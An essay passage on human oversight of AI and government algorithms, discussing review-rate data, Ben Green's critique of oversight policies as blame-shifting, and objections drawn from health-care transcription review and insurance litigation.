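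The right amount of review also depends on how well the software flags cases it may have gotten wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same overall reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 files a day, the first system would need 40 reviewers and the second 30. A uniform cap or sampling rate would not account for this difference.

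### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people can't reliably do the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

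The argument also applies outside government. The state laws that bar insurers from relying solely on AI let an insurer defend its software in the same way.

Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the system goes into use. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas an ordinary sign-off rule leaves an overworked reviewer to find the faults.

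One could object that Green's first claim is too general, because some human review works well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But checking a transcript is easier than checking a diagnosis, and the paper also reports that human reviewers have particular trouble spotting omissions. Green could accept this result, since he asks for evidence that oversight works in each setting.

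A stronger reply is that a requirement for human judgement gives people something to enforce in court even when many reviewers ignore it, provided someone can obtain the records. The patients suing Cigna, for example, can rely on their plans' promise that a medical director would decide.

Critics could also doubt that governments would replace weak human oversight with the process Green wants, since governments might let the software decide instead. Review by an institution does not always happen in time either, as Utah's medical licensing board found with Doctronic.
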